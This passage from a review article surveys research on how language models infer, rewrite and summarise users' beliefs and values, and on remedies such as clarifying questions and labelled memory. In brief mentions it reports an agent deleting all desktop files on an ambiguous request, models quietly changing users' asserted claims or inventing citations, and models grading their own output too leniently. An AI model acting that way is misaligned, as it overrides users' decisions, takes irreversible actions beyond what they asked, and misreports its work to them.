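Someone who averages 5 for tradition and 4.5 overall gets 0.5, so tradition matters to them a little more than most other values.

A language model then read each participant's chats and scored the same statements on their behalf. It chose the participant's own score 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two scores picked at random would match 16.7% of the time and be within one point of each other 44.4% of the time, so chance could account for much of the 63.6%. The table also gives a weighted kappa, in which an error of three points counts nine times as much as an error of one point.

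| Value | Same score | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Not upsetting others | 30.2% | 57.1% | 0.37 |
| Excitement and novelty | 34.9% | 61.9% | 0.37 |
| Equality and justice | 27.0% | 57.1% | 0.35 |
| Caring for people close to you | 47.6% | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Pleasure | 27.0% | 65.1% | 0.33 |
| Self-direction in action | 42.9% | 73.0% | 0.32 |
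| Personal safety | 23.8% | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Protecting nature | 36.5% | 69.8% | 0.26 |
| Being dependable | 38.1% | 79.4% | 0.24 |
| Power over people | 23.8% | 55.6% | 0.23 |
| Tolerance | 31.7% | 76.2% | 0.19 |
| Tradition | 19.0% | 54.0% | 0.15 |
| Obeying rules | 14.3% | 57.1% | 0.12 |
| Wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| A safe and stable society | 20.6% | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Public image | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
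| Self-direction in thought | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The bottom row shows why kappa is useful. The model came within one point on self-direction in thought almost three-quarters of the time, yet its kappa was practically zero. Presumably nearly everyone said that thinking for themselves was important, so a model could get close by giving everyone a high score, without detecting who cared more. Yun and colleagues report that the model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power. They suspect that this bias toward openness and autonomy came from its training data. If so, a model that fills gaps in people's arguments might also supply too many premises about personal freedom and too few about custom, although nobody tested this.

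Some of the disagreement came from the participants. Their answers to the three statements about self-direction in thought were barely consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha of 0.18, where 1 means perfectly consistent), so the model had little in the way of a stable score to match. On wealth, the model's answers were the inconsistent ones, with an alpha of −0.12 compared with 0.60 for the participants. The model distinguished between being rich, having the power that money brings and showing off expensive things, while people who valued one tended to value all three.

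### What the model made of silence

One participant scored the statement about a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2. The subject had never come up in his chats, and the model's explanation, written in his voice, was "not really something I think about". People seldom discuss national security with a friend, even if they care about it, just as they leave obvious premises out of their arguments. A model that assumes people don't care about what they don't mention will therefore miss some of their firmest beliefs.

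After reading the explanation, the participant said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment. For another participant, the model inferred a score of 5 without an explicit mention, using his interest in strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. His own score was also 5, and he admired how the model had pieced this together.

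Other errors came from reading too much into a detail. The model rated one man 2 for caring about wealth, citing his cheap kebab lunch as evidence, but he had rated himself 5. It rated another man 5 for wanting power over people, partly because he enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot, though he had rated himself 2.

### Which description people preferred

Participants also compared two charts of their values, without knowing that one came from a questionnaire they had answered shortly before and the other from the model. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, and five (25%) chose the model's. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the statements. Another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she would give stronger answers a second time. With only 20 participants, the true share of users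 who would prefer the model's chart could easily be much higher or lower.

In a third test, the model answered five questions as each participant. One was about wealth, and another was about whether community matters more than individual freedom. The other three were ones participants said they would use to vet a new friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" For each question, participants saw four unlabelled replies and rated how much each sounded like them, again from 1 to 6.

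| Source of the reply | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Views opposite to the participant's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Replies based on random values, unrelated to the participant, still scored around the middle of the scale. Some people gave them fair marks for being pleasant and general. The chat-based replies' scores of nearly 5 are therefore best compared with about 3.5, not with 1. One man gave the top score to both a reply based on his chats and its supposed opposite because he agreed with different parts of each. The ratings also combined content and style, so a reply could score well for its tone while getting the participant's opinion wrong.

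### Inferences from real ChatGPT histories

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users about inferences drawn from their own past conversations. Their software, the Reflective Layer, takes up to 100 recent conversations from each user. One model extracts facts from the user's messages, and a stronger model draws conclusions that go beyond those facts. In the researchers' example, a woman asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, and the software infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill.

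The software drew an average of 411 inferences per user from about 208 messages. Each user picked six that stood out, one from each of six categories such as goals, relationships and personality. The software added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category. This gave each user 12 inferences to rate, except one who had 11, for a total of 215.

Users rated the statement "This inference is accurate about me/my life" from 1 to 5. They agreed for 166 inferences (77.2%), were neutral about 15 (7.0%), and considered 34 (15.8%) inaccurate. These figures come from users judging inferences about themselves, unlike the 41.6% over-inference rate, which comes from invented personas. Even an unsupported guess counts as accurate if the user says it is true. The 215 inferences were not a random sample of the 7,395 that the software produced, and ChatGPT might never have drawn them.

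Users were comfortable with most of the inferences, but 14 of the 18 users were uncomfortable with at least one. Misrepresentation was one source of discomfort, and users rated 22 inferences low for both accuracy and comfort. In one case, the software treated a detail from a job advertisement that a user had pasted in as a fact about the user. In another, it treated a single request as a habit. At least 12 of the 34 inaccurate inferences were not among these 22, so complaints alone might not reveal errors that users find harmless.

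Users were also uncomfortable with the system having made 15 inferences that they rated as accurate. One concerned legal records related to a user's gender identity, and another revealed a researcher's unpublished ideas. Users did not think it would be valuable for the system to know 23 of the accurate inferences. Comfort also depended on who would use an inference. On average, users rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 with the AI company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it, and 2.34 with outside tools using it to act on the user's behalf. Because users may object to true attributions, a researcher who counts every objection as a misattribution will overestimate the error rate.

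Some inferences were wrong because the software misidentified why a user had written something. One user had brainstormed for a course called "acting for business", and the software recorded an interest in acting.

### How far to trust the user's verdict

People may accept a description because it is persuasive or flattering. They readily see themselves in vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. The middling scores for random replies in the VAPT study may be an example. Including these replies was a strength of the study, because they show how much approval a description can get without any knowledge of the person. Monteiro and colleagues included no deliberately false inferences for comparison, so we don't know how many false ones users would also have called accurate.

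Explanations make this problem harder. The man who had cared about national security seemed to give up his answer after reading a fluent argument for the opposite one. But other participants in the same study changed their answers because they learned from the model's explanation that they had misunderstood a statement, so a changed answer can also be a correction. Asking people for their answers before showing them the model's reasoning would at least reveal which ones it changed.

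People may also lack insight into their own values. One participant in the VAPT study told the chatbot, "I literally exist as if I'm embarrassed to exist", and the model gave her 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed. She gave herself 3 and said that she didn't care what other people thought. She may have been fooling herself, or distinguishing private embarrassment from public reputation, as another participant did when the model made the same mistake about him. Her chats fit either explanation. Another participant gave herself 5 for caring about nature, but thought the model's 2 was fair because she did little to protect it. Both scores could be right if hers measures what she cares about and the model's measures what she does.

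A third difficulty is that people may form a view only when someone asks. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a project in which 500 Americans discussed a moral question with a GPT-4 chatbot, such as how an AI system should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If a participant gave a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot could ask what value lay behind it, or about a time they had acted on that value. It then drafted a "values card", which participants could edit until they were satisfied.

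97% of participants arrived at a card, and they overwhelmingly agreed afterwards that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Those who began with slogans agreed as much as the others. Their agreement doesn't show whether the conversation revealed values they already had or helped them develop new ones. Similarly, the cat commenter might first consider the premise about animals' instincts when a model asks about it, and sincerely accept it.

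These objections are strongest when the user's verdict is treated as a report of what she thought earlier. They matter much less for what she is committed to now, because she can settle that in a way no observer can. If she understands the premise about animals' instincts and rejects it, she is not committed to it, even if a model can cite 20 messages that suggest otherwise. If she accepts it, other people can then hold her to it, even if she had never thought of it before.

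This authority has limits. She can withdraw her claim that declawing should be illegal, but she can't truthfully deny having made it. And if she rejects every premise that would connect claws with the law, her argument doesn't work.

Researchers measuring misattribution would need to ask a user separately whether she accepts a premise and whether she had relied on it. They could also include randomly invented premises to see how readily she accepts them.

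## How models change a user's argument when they rewrite it

Suppose the cat commenter asks a model to turn her two sentences into a letter to her councillor. The model writes in the first person, and she signs the result. If the letter includes "I believe animals have a right to follow their instincts", the model has attributed a belief to her more directly than a reply beginning "since you believe that..." would. The councillor can't tell that the model wrote the sentence, and may quote it back to her when she asks for money to neuter stray cats.

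A rewrite can also weaken a user's claims or leave some of them out. Once she sends a letter that the model rewrote, she is publicly committed to what it says, even if she never believed some of it.

### Style, emphasis and asserted content

Not every change to her wording changes what she is committed to.

| What the letter does | Kind of change |
|---|---|
| Says "Declawing should be prohibited by law" instead of "It should be illegal to declaw your cat" | Style |
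| Spends three paragraphs on fights with dogs and one line on instinct | Emphasis |
| Adds that declawing causes lifelong pain | Asserted content |
| Asks for a ban "unless a vet recommends the operation" | Asserted content |

One way to test whether a rewrite changes what the user asserted is to ask whether someone could accept one version and reject the other without contradicting herself. The last row shows such a change, because the commenter could want a complete ban and reject the exception for vets. The two sentences in the first row express the same demand, so the assertion is unchanged. Changes of emphasis are harder to classify. Readers of the second letter will probably think that dogs are her main concern, although she never says so.

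A rewrite misattributes a belief in the strict sense only if it changes what the user asserts and the user doesn't hold the new claim. The commenter may well believe that declawing causes lifelong pain, so that claim may not be a misattribution. Leaving something out usually makes her say less without attributing anything to her, but leaving out an exception makes her claim broader. If she had written the exception for vets herself and the model had deleted it, she would appear to demand a ban that she doesn't want.

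### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without a model, and 55 could use one as much as they liked. Many of the 55 hardly used it. Before analysing the results, the researchers separated the heavy users from those who had ignored the model or asked it only for information and advice. They sorted people using the chat transcripts, the essays and people's own estimates of their use.

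GPT-4o then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a model. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 17% or from 40% to 68%. The reported significance test suggests the larger rise. The test covered 71 people, which implies 26 heavy users, and its result (t = 2.439) fits 18 neutral essays in each group, or 18 of 45 (40%) without a model and 18 of 26 (69%) among heavy users. These counts are only an estimate, because they give a relative increase of 73%, not the reported 68.9%.

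Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the model-written essays fail to convey what users think. But before writing, participants answered questions only about AI and their writing habits, so there was no earlier opinion about money to compare with the essay. Participants also chose how heavily to use the model. People without a firm opinion may be more willing to let a model write for them, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would remove this self-selection problem, but it would make any effect of heavy use harder to detect.

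One of the published chats shows how hard it is to tell whose opinion an essay expresses. The user asked for ideas, then told the model to argue that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't make them happy. The model's list of ideas may have suggested this conclusion. The user then asked for a paragraph of research on extreme wealth. The model chose a study in which happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year, and the user put this finding in the essay as a premise.

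### Student essays about self-driving cars

In the second part of their research, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised it. The researchers gave the drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it, or expand it. They tried each instruction with and without the expert's comments. Because the researchers wrote the instructions, the students' willingness to rely on a model could not affect the results.

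To measure changes of meaning, the researchers used embedding models to turn each whole essay into a list of numbers. They plotted the essays on a chart along the two directions in which these lists differed most, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way.

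An arrow on this chart combines changes in style, subject and content. Replacing casual words with formal ones throughout an essay may move the essay a long way, while changing "I would buy one" to "I would not buy one" may hardly move it. The chart also leaves out any difference outside its two directions. In one of these analyses, GPT-5 mini's shift was about 0.05 when it revised for grammar and at least 0.24 when it rewrote essays at a similar length. A grammar revision could still change an essay's conclusion despite the small shift.

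One student ended her draft by saying that self-driving cars will be "more of a hindrance to society than a help". The table compares her last paragraph with the version written by GPT-5 mini, which was supposed to revise only the grammar.

| Student's draft | GPT-5 mini's version | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| "In general" | "On balance" | Style |
| The cars will be more of a hindrance than a help. | They are "likely" to be, "in the near term". | Asserted content |
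| They would be too expensive to use across the country. | They bring "costly implementation challenges". | Asserted content |
| Time and energy are better spent on ordinary cars and driver education. | This is true "for now", and careful testing of self-driving cars should continue. | Asserted content |

The model's most important change was to add a time limit to the student's prediction about self-driving cars, which had none. A reply that the cars will be safe and cheap in 30 years contradicts her draft but not the model's version. None of the model's changes corrects a grammatical mistake. When the student revised the essay herself after reading the expert's comments, she kept all three sentences of that paragraph word for word. Nobody showed her the model's version, so she couldn't confirm or reject it, but keeping her wording is good evidence that she still meant what she had written.

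Another student wrote that she was wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one, partly because she finds driving calming. Under the general instruction, GPT-5 mini wrote that she supported their continued development and would not buy one "at this time". It also removed her point about finding driving calming, a reason that would still apply if the technology improved. Her own revision instead argued against making the cars popular at all. Her essay had opened with a car crash that injured friends on their way to meet her. In the expanded version, she remembers "laughing, distracted, in a rush" on the trip, as if she had been in the car.

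Abdulhai and colleagues chose these essays to illustrate different kinds of student writing, so the essays don't show how many of the 86 conclusions changed. The researchers describe the models' revisions as shifting in a shared direction, towards support for self-driving cars. That description fits the second student's essay better than the first student's, which still opposes the cars after GPT-5 mini's revision, though less firmly.

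Models can also make opinions seem more extreme. Readers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment rated writers' political opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the writers had used AI. The tasks may explain why this result differs from the one for essays about money. Röttger and colleagues' models always received the writer's position on a proposal and had to present it, while the people writing about money could ask for an essay without taking a position. Readers also rated the AI-assisted writers as 7.8 points more confident, so some of the apparent extremism may come from a more assertive style rather than different claims.

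AI assistance also changed readers' impressions less when the model had the writer's own paragraph to work from, because the writer's reasons left it less to invent. Averaged over 20 ratings of the writer and the text, the change was 10.5 points when the model had seen only a number for the writer's level of agreement, 6.0 points when it had to improve the writer's paragraph, and 4.8 points when it had to rewrite it.

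### Studies that found little change of meaning

Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, had models improve the same student essays, along with texts from other collections, and compared the results using 57 measures. They concluded that rewriting does not change what arguments mean. The measures they class as semantic include a text's emotional tone and the structure that links its parts. A model could change "will" to "is likely to" without much effect on either.

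They also compared ten texts from each collection with the originals by hand. Llama 3.1 mostly kept the structure of the argument, including weak points. One student had claimed that GPS could confuse a self-driving car into going down a flight of stairs, and the model left the claim in without explaining it. This didn't improve the essay, but it was faithful to the student. Llama was less faithful when a text cited sources. It sometimes invented more of them, so a student who submitted the rewrite would be vouching for publications that don't exist.

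Llama's rewrites of students' first drafts contained an average of 4.9 fewer premises than the originals, and its rewrites of their final drafts contained 8.9 fewer. These figures may overstate the loss, because the software that counted premises labelled whole sentences and Llama often merged sentences, so two premises joined by "and" would count as one. Two reviewers with a background in computer science preferred the rewritten texts 79% of the time, without knowing which were which. However, they were judging quality, and dropping something the author believes can improve a text.

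In personal stories, most of the measured changes were stylistic. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 first-person stories. When asked simply to improve a story, all three used longer words, more commas, fewer contractions and fewer words like "I" and "my". Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third.

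The models also used fewer words such as "because" and "therefore", which matters more for arguments. If a rewrite of the cat comment drops "because", the argument is less explicit than the original, and the reader has to work out that the sentence about claws is meant as a reason.

The rewrites also added content to some of the stories. One writer described messaging a stranger with a worrying username, and explained that they love to keep everyone around them happy. Claude had been told to preserve the writer's voice, but its version made two claims that only the writer can confirm: that they have a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see that others are all right, and that they did not feel proud afterwards, a subject they hadn't mentioned.

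To check that the models had kept the content, van Nuenen measured how similar the embeddings of each story and its rewrite were:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths when drawn as arrows. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 0.90, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84, while random pairs of texts averaged 0.22. Van Nuenen takes these scores as confirmation that the models mainly changed the form of the stories.

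Abdulhai and colleagues used the same embedding model in some of their analyses and drew almost the opposite conclusion. Both sets of measurements can be right because they make different comparisons. A rewritten story is much closer to its original than to a random story, but it may still be further from the original than the author's own revision would have been. Neither comparison can reliably detect a single changed commitment. Finding one requires comparing the two texts claim by claim, as in the table about self-driving cars.

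### Whether writers catch the changes

A writer can reject any of these changes, but writers often accept text that they should question. In an experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students wrote a data analysis proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. The researchers had designed four of the suggestions to be flawed. One, for example, added an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion adopted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones. Students who also had to justify their choices in writing adopted 41% of the flawed ones.

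These flaws concerned theories, data and structure, and students may be more alert to a false statement of their own opinion. But writers have less reason to look closely at fluent text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, a 2025 experiment on scientific abstracts, participants who didn't know who had written an abstract made substantially fewer edits to AI-written ones, largely because of qualities such as readability. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI's abstracts more. Few edits may therefore mean that a text is easy to read, that it is accurate, or that the person checking it lacks the expertise to find its mistakes.

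Writers can also overestimate how much they have made a text their own. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) had people edit a model's drafts to match their own style. They thought the edited drafts sounded more like them, but the drafts were still much closer in style to the model's writing. The study tested style, though, and people who don't notice that a sentence is unlike their own writing may still notice that they disagree with it.

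Sometimes a model writes the whole judgment and a person submits it. Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 reviews of papers submitted to an AI conference. For each paper, they compared one human review with one that detection software had classified as written by a model. Scores were higher on average in the models' reviews (4.43 versus 4.13), which also mentioned the paper's clarity less often. The two reviews came from different reviewers, so the gap in scores doesn't show that anyone submitted a score they disagreed with.

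### Summaries of people's opinions

A summary rewrites someone's opinion in the third person, usually for readers who won't see the original. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) includes a scoring guide for review summaries that distinguishes several ways of misstating opinions. Suppose 100 residents write to the council about declawing. Sixty want a complete ban, 25 want a ban with medical exceptions, and 15 oppose any ban.

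| Error | What the summary might say |
|---|---|
| Missing opinion | Residents want a ban, some of them with medical exceptions. |
| Reversal | Most residents oppose a ban. |
| Dilution | Some residents have concerns about declawing. |
| Flattening | Residents have mixed views. |
| Unsupported opinion | Residents want vets who declaw cats to lose their licences. |

The third and fourth summaries are hard to call false, since some residents have concerns and their views differ. They mislead mainly through emphasis, by obscuring that 85 of the 100 residents want some kind of ban. The second and fifth credit residents with opinions that aren't in their letters.

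The guide compares a summary with the reviews, not with what the reviewers say they meant. One person can check a model's summary of their own view, as participants did before the political conversations in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but a summary of a group's views is harder for its members to check. A resident who wants a complete ban and reads that "residents have mixed views" may assume that the others disagreed with her.

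## Consequences of misattribution and ways to prevent it

A misattributed premise is often harmless. If a model tells the cat commenter that she must think indoor cats get into fights, she can reply that she doesn't, and she loses only a few seconds. The mistake does more damage if she gives up her argument because of it, if she adopts the premise without noticing, or if the assistant saves the premise in its memory. An agent, which is a model that can take actions like sending emails or changing files, may also act on the premise.

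### Four routes to harm

Suppose the commenter asks whether her argument makes sense, and the model assumes she accepts the animal rule (that the law should forbid any operation that deprives an animal of something it needs for its instincts). The model replies that her principle would outlaw neutering. She volunteers at a clinic that neuters strays, so she decides she was wrong about declawing and drops the subject.

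For this to happen, the model has to supply a premise she doesn't hold, its reply has to depend on that premise, and she has to miss the mistake. Models readily supply such premises. For example, Feng and Hunter's pipeline added premises about harmful gases and damage to health to a complaint about the smell of landfills. The evidence that replies depend on these premises is less direct. Cheng and colleagues changed models' replies by changing what the models represented about users, but those were assumptions about what users wanted, not premises. The commenter knows her own views, but she may miss the mistake because the reply contradicts nothing she wrote. To object, she has to see that the point about neutering depends on a rule she never stated.

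A reading that is too generous can also mislead her. If the model supplies the qualified rule, with its exception for good reasons, it may tell her that her argument is sound, and she would then learn of the argument's weakness from her neighbour instead. Mistakes can also affect later replies, as they did in Munnangi and Savage's medical conversations.

A user can also come to treat the model's premise as her own. For example, the model adds a premise to her letter about declawing, she leaves it in, and she later gives it as her reason when someone asks why declawing should be illegal. The evidence is strongest that users leave such premises in. In Röttger and colleagues' study, writers left most paragraphs unedited even when a model had invented every reason. In Tao and colleagues' study, students adopted most of the flawed suggestions when they only had to accept or reject them.

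This is only indirect evidence that people adopt premises, because someone can leave a sentence in a letter and never think of it again. The man in Yun and colleagues' study who gave up his own answer about national security did seem to change his mind, but he was one person, and he had just read the model's explanation. A direct test would record people's reasons before they saw the model's reply, then ask for them again weeks later, when they could no longer see it.

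If an assistant saves a wrong premise, the mistake can outlast the conversation. Suppose the commenter asks for arguments against declawing, and the assistant records that she opposes any interference with animals' instincts. A month later she asks for a leaflet about the clinic, and the assistant writes a half-hearted one because of that record. In Dash and colleagues' study, ChatGPT saved nearly all the memories without an explicit request. In Sun and colleagues' small pilot, the models never withdrew an inference in response to a later message that contradicted it. The user would therefore have to find the error herself.

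Many users may not know to look in saved memory for a chatbot's mistakes about them. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. A substantial group believed that a chatbot remembers things only within one conversation, so people start a new chat when the model gets stuck on a mistaken instruction. This clears the conversation but doesn't remove an entry from saved memory. Another participant was unsure whether chatbots had memory at all. The interviews can't show how common these beliefs are, because the participants were few and all young.

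An agent may act on a wrong assumption before the user has seen it. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, gives a hypothetical example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). The request could mean tidying or deleting, and the assistant has the access to act on whichever reading it chooses. An agent could also email the councillor in the commenter's name and state the animal rule. Withdrawing that email would be harder than correcting a chat reply, particularly if the councillor had already forwarded it.

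### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. This encourages models to infer more about users, but the Spec also limits what they should do with those inferences.

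*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the spec's warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Such a model undermines people's agency by substituting its judgment for theirs. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think about it, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they will eventually make.

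KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article about the update, describes a new section on using memories, earlier conversations and other context. Several of its rules concern attribution:

- The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- It should not save a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one.
- A preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.
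- If something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask.

An agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. Information can also be true but out of place. If a user once told the model that she was pregnant, it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues.

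According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company had already clarified in August how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The two sets of rules complement each other, since one covers beliefs users have expressed and the other covers what a model infers about those users.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), says that the company's model, Claude, should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, and respect their right to make their own decisions. OpenAI similarly wants its models to look beyond the literal words without making people's decisions for them.

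Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in how they give guidance. Anthropic prefers to explain the reasons for a principle and let Claude apply it. It accepts that rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but argues that they can work badly in unforeseen situations. OpenAI's rule about separating statements from inferences would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could give a model a conversation, ask what the user had said and what the model had inferred, and check the answer. It is harder to test whether an interpretation was "too liberal", because people disagree about that. But a general instruction not to read too much into a request would cover a premise the model adds to a letter, which a rule about stored preferences may not.

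Neither document shows how the models actually behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that several principles already settle many of the Spec's new examples, so those examples help little with difficult cases.

Charity and accuracy can conflict under these rules. A model may predict that the commenter would, on reflection, accept an exception for a cat with a tumour in its paw. Most people probably would, and the exception improves her letter. But if the model simply adds it, it treats its prediction as her decision. Under the Spec's approach, the model should mention the case and let her decide.

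A request to "make my argument stronger" is less clear, because she is inviting the model to add premises. The model can do so honestly if it presents them as suggestions. If she only wants a tidier letter, it can leave the premise unstated. "Declawing should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence and instinct" works in a letter and attributes no general rule to her. Mowshowitz reports that under the new Spec, models should cover the possible readings of an ambiguous request where they can, and leaving an argument incomplete sometimes does this better than completing it.

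### Asking, answering conditionally and offering a choice

When the missing premise affects the reply, a model has at least three ways to avoid guessing. The table shows how each might work if the commenter asks whether her argument makes sense.

| Remedy | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Why do you think a cat's need for its claws should settle what the law says? |
| Conditional reply | If you are assuming that the law should forbid any operation that stops an animal following its instincts, your argument also rules out neutering. If you only mean operations that leave a cat unable to defend itself, it doesn't, but someone could object that indoor cats have nothing to fight. |
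| Choice of premises | Which of these is closest to your view? (a) The law should protect a cat's ability to defend itself. (b) The law should protect every animal's instincts. (c) Declawing is cruel. (d) None of these, or I hadn't thought about it. |

The model learns the most about the commenter from the clarifying question because it doesn't suggest an answer. That question is also the hardest for her, since she has to put into words, before getting any help, something she may never have considered. A narrower question, such as "Would you ban neutering too?", is easier to answer, but the model learns only that she rejects one premise. The narrower question may also change her view.

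The conditional reply saves her a turn, since she can read the part that applies and ignore the rest. It is a good option when only one premise is uncertain, but it gets longer with each additional one. Three assumptions that could each be true or false give 2³ = 8 combinations to cover. The reply is also less useful if it has a single "if" and leaves out the alternative, because she may take "if you are assuming that all surgery on animals is wrong, you are mistaken" to mean that this is the natural reading of her words.

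A list of premises is easy to use and may include one she would have struggled to express, but it can also lead her to pick whichever sounds best. Without the last option, someone who had no premise in mind would have to claim one. Even with that option, her choice shows only that she accepts the premise. The model may also fail to list her actual reason. If she believes that owners who can't live with scratched furniture shouldn't keep cats, none of the first three options fits.

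All three remedies work only if the model detects the ambiguity. A model that treats the animal rule as the obvious reading won't ask about it, put it after an "if" or offer an alternative.

### When a question is worth asking

Frequent questions annoy people, especially questions they can't answer. Willison (2026) quotes feedback that Theo Browne sent to OpenAI after testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Browne had told the model to make a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours later, it had stopped to ask which of two video files a reviewer was writing to. The reviewer was presumably one of the model's own helper programs. Browne complained that no user could understand such a question, let alone help answer it.

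Asking users to confirm every attribution would also produce many unnecessary questions. If a model gets a quarter of its attributions wrong, three out of four of its questions will only confirm a correct guess.

A simple way to decide is to compare the expected benefit of a question with its cost. The model should ask if

q × p × L > c

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, q is the chance that the user's answer would prevent the mistake, and c is the cost of asking. The table measures costs in minutes of the user's time, using invented numbers.

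| Situation | p | L | q | Expected benefit | c | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter asks in a chat whether her argument makes sense | 25% | 2 | 90% | 0.45 | 1 | No |
| An agent is about to send her letter to the councillor | 25% | 60 | 90% | 13.5 | 1 | Yes |
| An agent asks a user about its own video files | 50% | 60 | 0% | 0 | 1 | No |

The model's uncertainty about her premise is the same in the first two rows, but a mistake in the letter would harm her much more. In the third row, asking a question is useless however harmful a mistake would be, because the user doesn't know the answer. Asking is also useless if every plausible premise calls for the same reply, since L is then zero. For example, the commenter's views on neutering don't affect how to correct her spelling.

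OpenAI's rules roughly follow this reasoning. Unclear requests have a high p, while sensitive matters and actions with serious consequences have a high L. The 2025 version told models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals", and to ask questions where appropriate. The new version also lets a model state its assumption instead of asking. This disrupts the user less because the work can continue, and it works well when the action is easy to reverse. For example, an agent could clean up a desktop by moving everything into one folder and telling the user where it is. Stating the assumption is a poor choice for an email, because the councillor may have read the email by the time the user sees the assumption.

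Any such rule is weak because the model has to estimate p. A model trained mainly on text written by the majority may put p at 5% when it is really 30%, and so not ask. Users with less common premises would then get the most wrong guesses and too few questions. Developers could check for this by taking cases where the model's guess was wrong and comparing how often it had asked users with common views and users with uncommon ones.

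### Labels and editable memory

A model can label what it stores or writes about a user as stated or inferred. For the commenter, a labelled memory might read "Said: it should be illegal to declaw your cat" and "Inferred: opposes operations that interfere with animals' instincts". If she later asks about neutering, the label marks the second entry as a guess. In a letter drafted for her, the model could put a suggested premise in brackets or a different colour until she approves it.

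The main difficulty is that the model usually assigns the labels itself, and models can be much too lenient when they classify their own output, as MirageBench showed for Qwen3-8B. The label "said" can also mislead, because someone who asks for three arguments against declawing may not oppose it. Storing the user's exact words with the date and the original request would help, because a later reader could see why an entry was made. This takes more storage and keeps more private information, which some users would dislike more than an occasional mistake.

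Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study wanted to review, edit, delete and categorise memories, and to control what the system had inferred about them. Editing lets users, who know the right answer, correct the record, but it also leaves them to do the work. GPT-5.5 had stored 125 attributes by the end of Sun and colleagues' pilot. Checking them at ten seconds each would take about 21 minutes, and a long history could produce many more attributes.

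Few people will regularly check an assistant's memory for mistakes. The assistant could reduce the work by asking the user about an inferred entry only when it first affects a reply. It could also delete inferences that go unused for several months. Neither approach requires opening a settings page, so both would suit users who don't know that the memory exists.

### Training models to infer more

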